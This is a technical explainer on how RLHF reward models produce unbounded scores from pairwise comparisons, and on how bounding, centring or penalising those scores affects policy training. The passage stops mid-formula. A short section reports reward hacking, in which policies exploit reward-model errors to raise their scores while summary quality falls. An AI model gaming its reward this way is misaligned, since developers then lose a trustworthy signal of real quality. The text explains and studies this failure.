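# How reward models output scores, and what bounding those scores does to preference optimisation

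## How a reward model turns a response into a score

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, or score, meant to reflect how much people would prefer that response. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training language models on judgments of their output. They use the scores in place of human judges, who could not keep up with the volume of text. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) reproduced an early OpenAI experiment on summarising Reddit posts. Each reward model learned from about 93,000 human comparisons, and the language model then trained on a million scored summaries.

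Most reward models place no upper or lower limit on the score, but some confine it to a range such as 0 to 1. The effect of a bound depends on how the reward model learns its scores and how the next stage of training uses them.

### The pipeline

OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) set the pattern for training language models this way. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) extended the method from summaries to general instructions and introduced the InstructGPT models.

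InstructGPT's training began with supervised fine-tuning, in which a pretrained language model learned to imitate responses that human labelers had written to about 13,000 prompts. Labelers then ranked between four and nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts. The reward model learned from pairs drawn from these rankings, each with a preferred and a rejected response. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs. In the last step, the fine-tuned model, now called the policy, wrote responses to about 31,000 prompts without human labels. The reward model scored each response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy to make high scores more likely.

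The labelers agreed with one another on about 73 per cent of comparisons, so preference data contain contradictions. The reward model therefore learns the probability that one response is preferred to another, rather than a fixed answer for each pair.

### The linear head

A reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model. A language model ends in an unembedding layer, which converts an internal vector into one number for every token in the vocabulary (a token is a word or a piece of one). Developers replace that layer with an output head that returns a single number.

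To score a response, the software joins it to the prompt, splits the text into tokens and adds a token that marks the end. The transformer, the main body of the network, computes a vector at every token. Each vector can draw only on its own token and the ones before it, so the vector at the last token is the only one that can reflect the whole response. This is the hidden state h, a list of d numbers; d was 2,048 in OpenAI's 1.3-billion-parameter summarisation model and 4,096 in the 6.7-billion one. The head multiplies each entry of h by a learned weight, adds up the products and adds a learned constant b:

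r = w·h + b

With d = 4,096, the head has only 4,097 parameters. Most of the computation behind the score happens in the transformer, which is usually trained along with the head. The formula doesn't limit r to a fixed range. Many transformers normalise h before it reaches the head, which keeps its length fairly steady, but the weights w can still grow. On validation data, the 6.9-billion-parameter reward models of Huang and colleagues had a mean score of 4.8, a minimum of −3.0 and a maximum of 11.8, averaged over four training runs. Their 1-billion-parameter models had a mean of 2.1, with scores from −5.5 to 8.3.

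The same head can produce a number at any token, but training uses only the number at the last token. In one summary that Huang and colleagues print, the output is −4.87 at the start, −1.83 two tokens before the end marker and 0.65 at the marker, and only the 0.65 is used as the score. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, found that the earlier numbers mean little. Standard reward models picked the better of two complete responses 84 to 94 per cent of the time, but only 48 to 60 per cent of the time when given the first half of each response, where guessing gives 50. A response that hits the length limit without an end marker has no properly trained score, and Huang and colleagues describe giving it a fixed −1.

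The head starts from random weights. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports drawing them from a normal distribution with mean zero and 1/(d+1) as its second parameter. Huang and colleagues found 1/√(d+1) in the code and call the published figure a typo, though the two agree if 1/(d+1) is the variance and 1/√(d+1) the standard deviation. For d = 4,096, the standard deviation is about 0.016. If the entries of h are typically about 1 in size, the initial scores are too. The random start affects the result enough that OpenAI trained between three and ten copies of a reward model from different seeds and kept the best.

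*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, 2021) calls the output head a "value head". In reinforcement learning, that term more often means the output head of the critic, a separate network that predicts the future reward of an unfinished response. The two heads can have identical shapes, but the reward model's head learns from human comparisons, while the critic's learns from the rewards given during policy training.

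The unbounded linear head is still standard. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, a survey from October 2026, gives it as the typical implementation. *CRISP* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026), which presents a reward model for culturally appropriate behaviour, adds a randomly initialised linear layer to a Qwen3 model and describes its output as "an unbounded scalar score". Some reward models use variants of this design. *OR Else* (2026) freezes the transformer and trains a small two-layer network of about a million parameters on top, but the last layer is still linear and the scores are still unbounded. ArmoRM, one of two production reward models examined in *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), predicts 19 separate objectives and weights them according to the prompt.

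### Learning from comparisons

Labelers say which response they prefer, and never what score it deserves. The Bradley-Terry model connects the two. It gives every response a positive strength p and assumes that a judge prefers A to B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). As Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out, reward modelling writes each strength as p = exp(r). An exponential is positive whatever r is, so the score r may be any real number. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r(A)) leaves

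P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. This sigmoid acts on the difference between two scores, called the margin. It puts no bound on either score.

Training maximises the probability that the model gives to the labelers' actual choices, which amounts to minimising, averaged over all pairs, the loss

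L = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

*Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a public reward model's scores for two answers to a question about what mitochondria do. One answer explains that they generate the cell's energy and scores 1.23. The other gives a long and mistaken account of protein synthesis and scores −0.92. The margin is 2.15, so the predicted probability that a person prefers the first answer is σ(2.15), or about 0.90. The loss is −log 0.90, or about 0.11. If the labeler had chosen the second answer, the loss would have been 2.26. If the two scores were equal, the loss would be log 2, or about 0.69.

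The slope of the loss determines how strongly each pair affects the network during training. Its size is 1 − σ(margin), which is about 0.10 for the mitochondria pair as labelled, 0.5 for a tie and 0.90 if the label were reversed. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin have little influence, but the slope never reaches zero, so scores can keep growing. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change it. This made it possible to set the constant b in InstructGPT's reward model so that the labelers' own demonstrations averaged 0.

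### Training the policy against the score

A policy that chased the score alone could drift into text unlike anything the reward model saw in training. The usual objective therefore charges for distance from the starting model. Write π for the policy, π₀ for the starting model, x for the prompt and y for the response. Training maximises the average, over responses that the policy itself writes, of

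r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and β sets the weight of the penalty on it. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* uses the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep responses close to those the reward model has learned to judge.

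If the policy could take any form, the objective would have an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt x sum to 1. Substituting this expression turns the objective into β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence from π to π*. The policy has no influence on the first term, and the second vanishes only when π equals π*.

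The size of scores matters as well as their order, because the ideal policy multiplies the starting model's odds of one response over another by exp(margin/β). Doubling every score has the same effect on this policy as halving β. At β = 0.05, the value in both summarisation projects, the mitochondria pair's margin of 2.15 gives a factor of exp(43), about 5 × 10¹⁸. Real training takes a limited number of small steps and stops far short of this factor, but it pushes the policy in the same direction.

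The studies that follow mostly use two algorithms to train the policy. One is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which raises or lowers the probability of tokens the policy has just generated and clips each update to keep it small. PPO also trains a critic to predict the reward. The difference between the reward a response received and the critic's prediction is the advantage, which sets the direction and size of the update. OpenAI's summarisation team used a separate network for the critic and initialised it with the reward model's parameters.

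Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does not use a critic. It samples several responses to the same prompt (eight in Yuan and colleagues' work) and computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average score from the response's score, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's scores. A response that scores above the group's average becomes more likely, even if every response in the group is poor.

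### When the score and the quality part

Reward hacking means raising the score by exploiting errors in the reward model while real quality stagnates or falls. Huang and colleagues saw it in their smallest policies. Two of the 1-billion-parameter runs moved unusually far from the starting model, to KL divergences of around 50 and 85, and reached higher values of the full objective, including the penalty. GPT-3.5, used as a judge, rated their summaries above the human-written ones less than 20 per cent of the time. The summaries contained words run together without spaces, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia".

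A language model acted as judge there, but OpenAI had already found the same pattern with human labelers. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* trained policies against an early reward model with a range of β values. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavier optimisation made them worse, until the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with human preference.

### Four places to limit a score

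Some theoretical work assumes that scores are bounded. For instance, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines both the true reward and the reward model as functions with values between −1 and 1. A linear head does not bound its scores, so a developer who wants limits has to impose them, and can do so at four points.

The training loss can include a term that penalises large scores while the head stays linear, which discourages extreme values without ruling them out. Other changes to training affect the scale of scores without bounding it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists subtracting a running mean, which recentres scores, and requiring a minimum gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses, which pushes those scores apart.

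The reward model's head can also bound the score. A sigmoid after the linear layer maps the raw score to a value between 0 and 1, while a tanh, a similar S-shaped function, maps it to a value between −1 and 1. Training still uses comparisons, but every gradient now passes through a function that flattens near its limits (saturation).

A developer can instead have the reward model output a quantity that is bounded by definition, such as a grade from 1 to 5 or a probability. Lambert describes outcome reward models, which learn from answers labelled 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect and return the probability that an answer is correct. They also use a sigmoid, but each label applies to a single answer, so the output has a meaning without a second answer to compare it with.

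Finally, a developer can bound the scores after training, without changing the reward model, by transforming them before they are used to train the policy. Yuan and colleagues rescaled the scores from their linear-head model and passed them through a sigmoid before GRPO. In some runs they also used a bounded output format, adding a second reward equal to a classifier's probability that the response was based on the right cultural norm. A transformation that always increases with the raw score preserves the reward model's ranking of responses and changes only how much the policy gains by moving up that ranking. A limit in the loss, the head or the output format applies earlier and can change the ranking that the reward model learns.

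## What comparison data determine about a score

Comparison data determine the margins between the scores of responses to the same prompt, in units set by the Bradley-Terry assumption. They measure small margins far better than large ones. They do not determine where on a scale the scores belong, whereas a bound fixes the ends of the scale, for example at 0 and 1.

### The missing zero point

Suppose one reward model gives response y to prompt x the score r(x, y), and another gives it r(x, y) + C(x), where C is any function of the prompt alone. For two responses A and B to the same prompt, the shifted model's margin is

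(r(x, A) + C(x)) − (r(x, B) + C(x)) = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

The two models predict the same probability for every comparison, so they have the same loss on any dataset. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives this as a proposition, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues call two such reward functions equivalent in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). A model could score every answer to a chemistry question near 50 and every answer to a cooking question near −3 and still fit the labels perfectly. The C(x) that a network learns depends on its random initialisation and on how it generalises between prompts. Adjusting the head's constant b, as the InstructGPT team did, shifts every score by the same amount, so the differences between prompts remain.

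A score of 2 therefore means nothing by itself. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), which proposes a reward model with graded outputs, notes that Bradley-Terry scores as a result offer no trusted threshold for accepting a response.

Adding a constant to every score does no harm while the score stays linear, but it matters once the score passes through a nonlinear function. The two mitochondria answers in the previous section scored 1.23 and −0.92. A sigmoid turns these into 0.77 and 0.28, a gap of 0.49. Adding 5 to both raw scores leaves the predicted preference at 0.90, so the comparison labels fit both versions equally well. But the sigmoid now gives 0.998 and 0.983, a gap of only 0.015.

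Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, point out that any nonlinear transformation has this sensitivity. They remove it by subtracting the score of a reference response to the same prompt, which gives a centred score:

r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref)

C(x) appears in both terms and cancels. The sigmoid of a centred score is the predicted probability that a person prefers the response to the reference. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations on "I can't answer that" as the reference. For helpfulness, they sampled 64 responses to each prompt from the starting model and used the estimated 85th percentile of their scores as the reference score. A stricter reference lowers every centred score, so the choice of reference determines which responses land on the flat part of the curve.

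A sigmoid in a reward model's head implicitly gives its scores a reference point. Two outputs can differ by a large margin only if their scores are on opposite sides of the midpoint, so training tends to put preferred responses above it and rejected ones below. The midpoint then corresponds to a typical response in the comparison data.

Comparisons between responses to different prompts could also determine C(x), up to one constant for the whole model, if they linked all the prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) finds that the Bradley-Terry model does not rule out such comparisons. In the paper's experiments, they produced better reward models, most clearly when the responses to a single prompt were close in quality. However, existing reward models supplied the labels, and people may find it hard to compare responses to different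 prompts, such as a good recipe and a good proof.

### Where the scale comes from

If people prefer A to B 90 per cent of the time, the Bradley-Terry model puts the margin between the two scores at log 9, or 2.20. This figure depends on the link, the function that turns a margin into a probability, which could equally be σ(c × margin) for any positive c. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, recover the Bradley-Terry model from a more general one with such a factor. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, mention a temperature that divides every score, and set it to 1. Halving every score and doubling c changes no prediction. But if c is fixed at 1, changing the scale of the scores changes the loss. For example, doubling the margin of 2.20 would predict that labelers prefer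 A 99 per cent of the time, when they prefer it 90 per cent of the time.

The shape of the link is an assumption too. Sun and colleagues derive it from a picture in which each annotator adds a personal bias to the true score of each response and picks the higher total. If the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution, the probability of preferring A is σ(Δ), where Δ is the margin, and the result is the Bradley-Terry model. If the difference follows a standard normal distribution, the probability is Φ(Δ), the cumulative normal curve, and the result is the Thurstone model of 1927. The same preference then corresponds to different margins:

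| Probability of preferring A | Margin, logistic link | Margin, normal link | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.67 | 1.6 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.28 | 1.7 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 2.33 | 2.0 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 3.09 | 2.2 |

Dividing the logistic margins by about 1.7 makes them nearly equal to the normal margins for moderate preferences, but no single constant works for the whole table. The margin for a 99.9 per cent preference is 6.3 times the margin for a 75 per cent preference under the logistic link, and 4.6 times under the normal link. Both links put responses in the same order.

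Both also assume that one number can represent the quality of a response. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 90 per cent of the time, no set of scores fits, because the three score differences must sum to zero. The best Bradley-Terry fit makes all three scores equal and predicts 50 per cent for every pair. When Zhang and colleagues tested reward models on cyclic preferences, the Bradley-Terry models were no more accurate than guessing. Their model, which represents each response by a vector, was almost always right.

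### How much one comparison measures

Statisticians use Fisher information to express how precisely data can measure an unknown quantity. For a single comparison, it is the squared slope of the probability with respect to Δ, divided by the variance of the outcome. The slope is σ'(Δ) = σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)), and the variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability σ(Δ) is the same expression, so the information is simply σ'(Δ). With n independent comparisons of the same pair, the standard error of the estimated margin is about 1/√(nσ'(Δ)). A standard error of 1 therefore takes

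n = 1/σ'(Δ) = 2 + exp(Δ) + exp(−Δ)

comparisons. This is 4 when the responses are equally good, 11 at the mitochondria pair's margin of 2.15, 57 at a margin of 4 and about 1,100 at a margin of 7. At 7, labelers pick the worse response about once in 1,100 comparisons, so even a sample of that size contains one reversal on average, and more than a third of such samples contain none.

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) find the same factor in *Reviving The Classics* when they work out which pairs are worth annotating. They observe that a match between a world chess champion and a beginner reveals little about either player. They recommend pairs with moderate gaps whose hidden states differ in varied ways. Near-ties give a good estimate of the margin in absolute terms but leave its sign in doubt, so they don't suit every purpose. The error as a fraction of the margin is smallest at about Δ = 2.4, where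 labelers agree 92 per cent of the time. This fits Sun and colleagues' finding that wider gaps helped when the responses to one prompt were too alike.

Labelers almost never judge the same pair hundreds of times. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with a public chatbot arena that compared 130 models 1.7 million times, an average of more than 26,000 comparisons per model. Preference datasets for reward models often contain half as many comparisons as responses, so each response appears only once. The reward model has to infer a large margin between two responses from smaller gaps between other responses.

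Inferring a large margin through intermediate responses can take far fewer comparisons than measuring it directly. Suppose two intermediate responses divide a margin of 7 into three equal steps. Estimating the total with a standard error of 1 then takes about 37 comparisons per step, or 112 in all, which is a tenth of the number needed when comparing the two ends directly. However, the inferred preference between the ends depends on the link function. Three steps at 91 per cent agreement imply a preference of 99.91 per cent under the logistic link and 99.997 per cent under the normal link.

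Policy training is most sensitive to the margins that comparisons measure least accurately. Wang and colleagues imagine two responses, one that beats the reference 99 per cent of the time and another that does so 99.9 per cent of the time. In 100 comparisons with the reference, the weaker response would lose about once and the stronger one probably never. Their scores differ by 2.31, so with β = 1 the ideal policy multiplies the odds of the stronger response relative to the weaker one by 10. With β = 0.05, as in the summarisation projects, the factor is about 10²⁰.

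### Costs that grow exponentially with the range

Theoretical work on RLHF usually assumes that true scores lie within some range R, and many of its guarantees get worse like exp(R) as the range widens. The cause is the small slope of the sigmoid at large margins. Zhu and colleagues study a linear head on fixed hidden states of length at most L, with weights of length at most B, so that no score exceeds LB in size. Their bound on the error in the weights is proportional to 1/γ, where

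γ = 1/(2 + exp(−LB) + exp(LB))

This is σ'(LB), the information in one comparison at a margin of LB. The error also shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons, so the number that guarantees a given accuracy grows like exp(2LB). *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) analyses online training, in which labelers compare new responses as the policy improves. It gives an error bound with a factor of exp(2R) and, in a footnote, calls exponential dependence on the range "an intrinsic feature of the Bradley-Terry model".

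Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* that this scaling can be avoided. Earlier analyses had bounded the error in predicted preferences, then divided by the slope σ'(Δ) to bound the error in scores. Dividing loosens the bound little when the two responses are close in quality. It loosens the bound most when one response comes from the current policy and the other from the weak starting model, because the policy soon wins nearly every comparison, where the slope is close to zero, even with responses far below the best available.

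Their algorithm, SE-POPO, therefore works in about R stages. Each stage improves the policy by comparing its responses with those of a fixed opponent, and the improved policy becomes the opponent for the next stage. Each stage has to raise the score by only a constant amount, much as the three-step measurement above replaced one large margin with smaller ones. The number of comparisons needed grows as R⁷, which is steep but no longer exponential. The main theorem assumes that preference probabilities are linear in known features.

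The experiments give the explanation modest support. Chen and colleagues ran three rounds of training on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The final policy beat the starting model 91.2 per cent of the time when both responses in each training pair came from the current policy, and 89.4 per cent when one came from the starting model. SE-POPO reached a win rate of 73.3 per cent on held-out prompts, slightly above the 73.0 per cent for the algorithm in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*.

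Chen and colleagues avoid needing exponentially many comparisons because a policy can improve without an accurate estimate of every large margin. Measuring those margins still takes as many comparisons as before. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) builds an explicit error bar around each estimated margin. The error bar's theoretical width is again proportional to 1/σ'(S), where S limits the size of the weights, but in practice they replace that width with a value set from past comparisons.

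The range R in these results describes people's preferences, so a bounded head does not reduce it. If some true margins reach 7 and the head cannot produce margins that large, the reward model's estimates of them will be stable but too low, instead of large and uncertain.

### Which uses survive which changes

The freedom to shift or stretch a score matters only if it affects the next stage of training. In this example, a prompt has only four possible responses, with scores of 3, 2, 0 and −1. The starting model gives each a probability of 1/4, and β = 1. The table shows the ideal policy under the KL penalty and the advantages that GRPO computes from the group's standardised scores.

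| Scores used | Ideal policy with KL penalty | Group-standardised advantages |
|---|---|---|
| r = 3, 2, 0, −1 | 0.70, 0.26, 0.03, 0.01 | 1.26, 0.63, −0.63, −1.26 |
| r + 5 | 0.70, 0.26, 0.03, 0.01 | 1.26, 0.63, −0.63, −1.26 |
| 2r | 0.88, 0.12, 0.002, 0.0003 | 1.26, 0.63, −0.63, −1.26 |
| σ(r) | 0.33, 0.30, 0.21, 0.16 | 1.08, 0.82, −0.54, −1.37 |
| σ(r + 5) | 0.252, 0.251, 0.250, 0.247 | 0.87, 0.79, −0.03, −1.62 |

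Every row ranks the responses in the same order, so best-of-n selection, which samples n responses and keeps the one with the highest score, picks the same response whichever row it uses. The shift doesn't change the ideal policy, because exp(C(x)/β) multiplies every response's weight and cancels when the weights are divided by their sum. Doubling the scores concentrates the policy more on high-scoring responses, just as halving β would. The last two rows apply the same sigmoid to raw scores that fit the labels equally well, yet one policy favours the best response over the worst by two to one and the other barely differs from the starting model.

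More generally:

| Use of the score | Add C(x) | Multiply by a positive constant | Apply any increasing function within a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | same | same | same |
| Best-of-n selection | same | same | same |
| Bradley-Terry probabilities and loss | same | changes | changes |
| Ideal KL-penalised policy, fixed β | same | changes | changes |
| Group-standardised advantages | same | same | changes |
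| One acceptance threshold for all prompts | changes | changes, unless it is 0 | changes |

The entries for functions that "change" a result exclude special cases, such as an increasing function that is only a shift. In real training, PPO's critic has to learn C(x) before the shift drops out of the advantages, and until then the shift adds noise. Group standardisation in GRPO removes the scale only if the KL penalty is kept out of the score being standardised. If the penalty were subtracted from the score first, doubling the scores would reduce the penalty's relative weight.

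Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, since an increasing transformation of the true score leaves the best response unchanged. They tested this with a classifier trained on individual responses, labelled 1 if preferred and 0 if rejected, without using the pairing. The classifier's raw output served as the score. Across more than 12,000 runs with simulated annotators, the classifiers generally beat Bradley-Terry models and their performance fell less as label errors increased, though Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10 per cent of the labels were wrong.

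All of these runs measured quality by best-of-n selection with n = 500, because training a separate policy for each run would have required too many resources. Best-of-n selection depends only on the order of the scores, so the results cannot show that order is enough when training a policy with a KL penalty. It is not enough in that case, because doubling the scores of the four responses above preserves their order but raises the best response's probability from 0.70 to 0.88.

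## Why scores trained on comparisons keep growing

The Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the margin between preferred and rejected scores grows, because its slope never reaches zero. If a reward model can order every training pair correctly, no finite scores minimise the loss, and longer training keeps widening the margin. Developers can penalise scores, change the loss or soften the labels to restrain this growth without bounding the output, but only some of these methods give the margin a finite best value.

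### A loss with no minimum

Suppose a reward model with a linear head orders all n training pairs correctly, so that the margins m₁ to mₙ are all positive. Multiplying the head's weights by t multiplies every margin by t, and the average loss becomes

L(t) = (1/n) × [log(1 + exp(−t m₁)) + … + log(1 + exp(−t mₙ))]

Every term shrinks towards 0 as t grows, so the loss can get arbitrarily close to 0. It can't reach 0, because log(1 + exp(−m)) is positive for any finite margin m. The loss therefore has no minimum at finite scores. For the loss to approach 0, every margin has to grow, since a single pair left at a margin of 2 adds 0.13/n to the loss.

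The margin m grows slowly. When m is large, the slope of the loss is about exp(−m). A margin that grows at this rate increases with the logarithm of training time, so training for ten times as many steps adds only about 2.3 to m.

A large enough network can often fit every label in a preference dataset, including the mistaken ones, because labels cannot contradict each other when each response appears in only one comparison. If ten labelers split nine to one on a pair, the loss is lowest when the two scores differ by 2.20, but with a single label the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, so no finite difference minimizes it. Methods that train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model have the same problem.

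The same problem occurs in sports ratings. *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* (Glickman, 2026) gives the example of a player who beats an opponent in all five of their games. The best-fitting difference in strength is infinite, even though five wins cannot rule out a loss in the sixth game. Under a condition Ford published in 1957, finite estimates exist if and only if every possible group of competitors has at least one win and one loss against the competitors outside it. A single unbeaten competitor violates this condition, even if the other results include many upsets.

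Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, show how unbounded score growth can mislead a policy. In their example, three responses have true scores of 1, 0 and 0. Labelers compare the first with the second 1,000 times, which is enough to estimate the difference between their scores well, but compare the first with the third only once. The third response has a 0.27 probability of winning that comparison. If it wins, the fitted model scores it infinitely far above the best response, and a policy trained on these scores without a KL penalty would always choose it. Zhu and colleagues use the example to explain why a reward model's loss on held-out comparisons can rise after the first pass through the training data, as InstructGPT's developers had observed.

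### Where the growth appears in the network

A linear score, leaving out the constant b, is the product of three quantities: the length of the head's weight vector w, the length of the hidden state h, and the cosine of the angle between them. The margin splits in the same way:

margin = ‖w‖ × ‖h(preferred) − h(rejected)‖ × cos ψ

where ψ is the angle between w and the difference of the two hidden states. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, measured which factors grow. They trained reward models from four Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, with four random seeds each. The head's length stayed within about 2 per cent of its initial value of 1. The distance between preferred and rejected hidden states rose steadily, and its distribution developed a long upper tail.

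Hong and colleagues attribute the head's stability to its small gradient, whose length is (1 − σ(margin)) × ‖h(preferred) − h(rejected)‖. Early in training, the gradient is small because a language model's hidden states, h, lie close together. Later, it is small because the margins have grown, which brings 1 − σ(margin) close to zero.

The short training run may matter as much. One pass through 51,200 pairs in batches of 128 takes 400 updates, and the learning rates were between 3 × 10⁻⁶ and 5 × 10⁻⁶. With the usual Adam-type optimiser, each head weight could move by at most about 0.002, compared with a typical starting size of 0.02. The head might grow more in longer training. If the transformer were frozen, the hidden states could not move apart, so the head would have to grow for the scores to keep growing.

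Hong and colleagues attribute poor generalisation to the spread of hidden-state lengths, but their plots suggest that direction varies more than length. The lengths range from about 174 to 186 in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and from about 91 to 93 in the Llama model of the same size, so hidden states that are far apart in either model must point in different directions.

### Holding the average score at zero

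The remedy that Hong and colleagues propose, batch sum-to-zero regularisation, adds a penalty to the Bradley-Terry loss:

λ × (average of all scores in the batch)²

They describe the penalty as a restraint on extreme scores and give a gradient proportional to each response's own score, but differentiating the formula gives every score the same gradient. That gradient is λ/|B| times the batch average, where |B| is the number of pairs, so scores of 50 and 0.5 in the same batch receive the same push. If a batch's only scores are 50 and −50, the average is zero and so is the penalty. Because the preferred and rejected responses in a pair also receive the same push, the penalty has no direct effect on the margin between them. Any set of scores that averages zero in every batch can be doubled without penalty, and the combined loss still has no finite minimum.

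The penalty does restrain the freedom to shift scores. Let s be the average of the two scores in a pair. If batches are random, the expected penalty is λ times

(mean of s)² + (variance of s)/|B|

The first term fixes one constant for the whole model. The second weakly discourages differences in level between prompts, by a factor of 1/128 at the team's batch size. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) had already used a more direct version, which penalises (r(preferred) + r(rejected))² for each pair, to put several reward models on a common level so that taking the minimum or median of their scores would make sense. That penalty does not limit the margin between the two scores either.

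Despite this, the batch penalty helped in experiments. Hong and colleagues used the reward model ArmoRM in place of human judges to label one pair of responses for each training prompt. The responses came from 17 language models. The team then tested how well the trained reward models agreed with ArmoRM in four settings: other responses to the training prompts, new prompts, responses from four new language models, and both new prompts and new language models. The first test measures accuracy on pairs. The others use Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match, −1 when one reverses the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated. Each cell gives the result for the plain loss, then the result with the penalty at λ = 0.001.

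| Base model | Familiar prompts and writers (accuracy) | New prompts (τ) | New writers (τ) | Both new (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.813 → 0.813 | 0.616 → 0.620 | 0.512 → 0.525 | 0.507 → 0.521 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.842 → 0.842 | 0.684 → 0.685 | 0.560 → 0.562 | 0.557 → 0.557 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.848 → 0.849 | 0.679 → 0.702 | 0.620 → 0.640 | 0.609 → 0.631 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.850 → 0.854 | 0.705 → 0.720 | 0.592 → 0.599 | 0.587 → 0.611 |

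The gains are small, at most 0.024, and the larger ones are in the 3-billion-parameter models. Changing who wrote the responses did far more damage than changing the prompts, with or without the penalty.

In the next experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy was trained against each of the two 3-billion-parameter Qwen reward models. Training used RLOO, which has no critic and compares each response's score with the scores of other responses to the same prompt. With the plain reward model, the policy's ArmoRM score levelled off in the second half of training, while with the penalised one it kept rising. With the plain model, the policy's KL divergence also jumped early, to about 7.5, before its reward began to climb steadily.

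Hong and colleagues then trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on a public set of 80,000 preference pairs. On the benchmark RM-Bench, raising the penalty weight λ from 0 to 0.01 increased accuracy on hard pairs, in which the two responses differ subtly, from 47.8 to 55.7 per cent. Accuracy on easy pairs fell from 88.4 to 81.9 per cent, and overall accuracy stayed at about 70 per cent. The team argues that accuracy on hard pairs is a better predictor of a policy's quality. The penalty also changed the effective rank of the hidden states, which measures how many directions they occupy. Under the plain loss it was 23 on training data and 34 on RM-Bench, but with the penalty it was between 33 and 34 on both.

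For the final policy comparison, they chose λ = 0.001, which had given 52.1 per cent on hard pairs. They measured length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 judges the responses.

| Policy | Average response length | Adjusted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2,247 | 2.59% |
| Plain reward model | 2,180 | 8.41% |
| Penalised reward model | 1,337 | 9.02% |

The abstract's "7% increase" in win rate is relative, and amounts to 0.6 percentage points. The 39 per cent cut in length compared with the plain reward model's policy is much larger, but that reward model was another team's published checkpoint, so training differences other than the penalty may have contributed.

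### Penalties and losses that act on the margin

An L2 penalty, also called ridge regularisation, adds λ times the square of each score to the loss. Large positive and negative scores then cost the same, and cannot cancel. For a single pair with opposite scores, the best margin m satisfies

1 − σ(m) = λm

This gives a margin of about 3.4 at λ = 0.01 and 5.2 at λ = 0.001. The penalty also removes the freedom to shift all scores by a constant, since it is smallest when the scores centre on zero. An L2 penalty on the network's weights, instead of its scores, restrains growth less directly. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) trained agents in video games and simulated robotics from human comparisons of short clips. It penalised the reward model's weights and adjusted the penalty's strength until the loss on held-out comparisons was 1.1 to 1.5 times the training loss.

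The hinge loss max(0, c − margin), where c is a preset target, can replace the Bradley-Terry loss. Once a pair's margin reaches c, the pair stops pushing its scores apart because its gradient is zero. The margin can still grow past c, because other pairs can move the same scores. Hong and colleagues found that the hinge loss beat the Bradley-Terry loss in only 5 of the 16 combinations of model and test.

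Another version divided each margin by √(r(preferred)² + r(rejected)²) before applying the Bradley-Terry loss. This limits the margin to at most √2 and the predicted probability to about 0.80, however large the scores become. This version came last in all 16 combinations, which counts against the idea that a strict limit on the margin always helps.

A fourth variant added the terms −log σ(r(preferred)) and −log σ(−r(rejected)) to the loss, which raise each preferred score and lower each rejected score separately. It did worse than the plain loss in all 16 combinations, as Hong and colleagues had predicted. This fits Sun and colleagues' finding that Bradley-Terry models beat similar classifiers when labels contain few errors, since ArmoRM's labels follow its own scores exactly.

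The developers of InternLM2, a family of open language models from 2024, used a penalty that becomes infinite at fixed limits. For a score x, the barrier is

−(log(x + 5) + log(5 − x))

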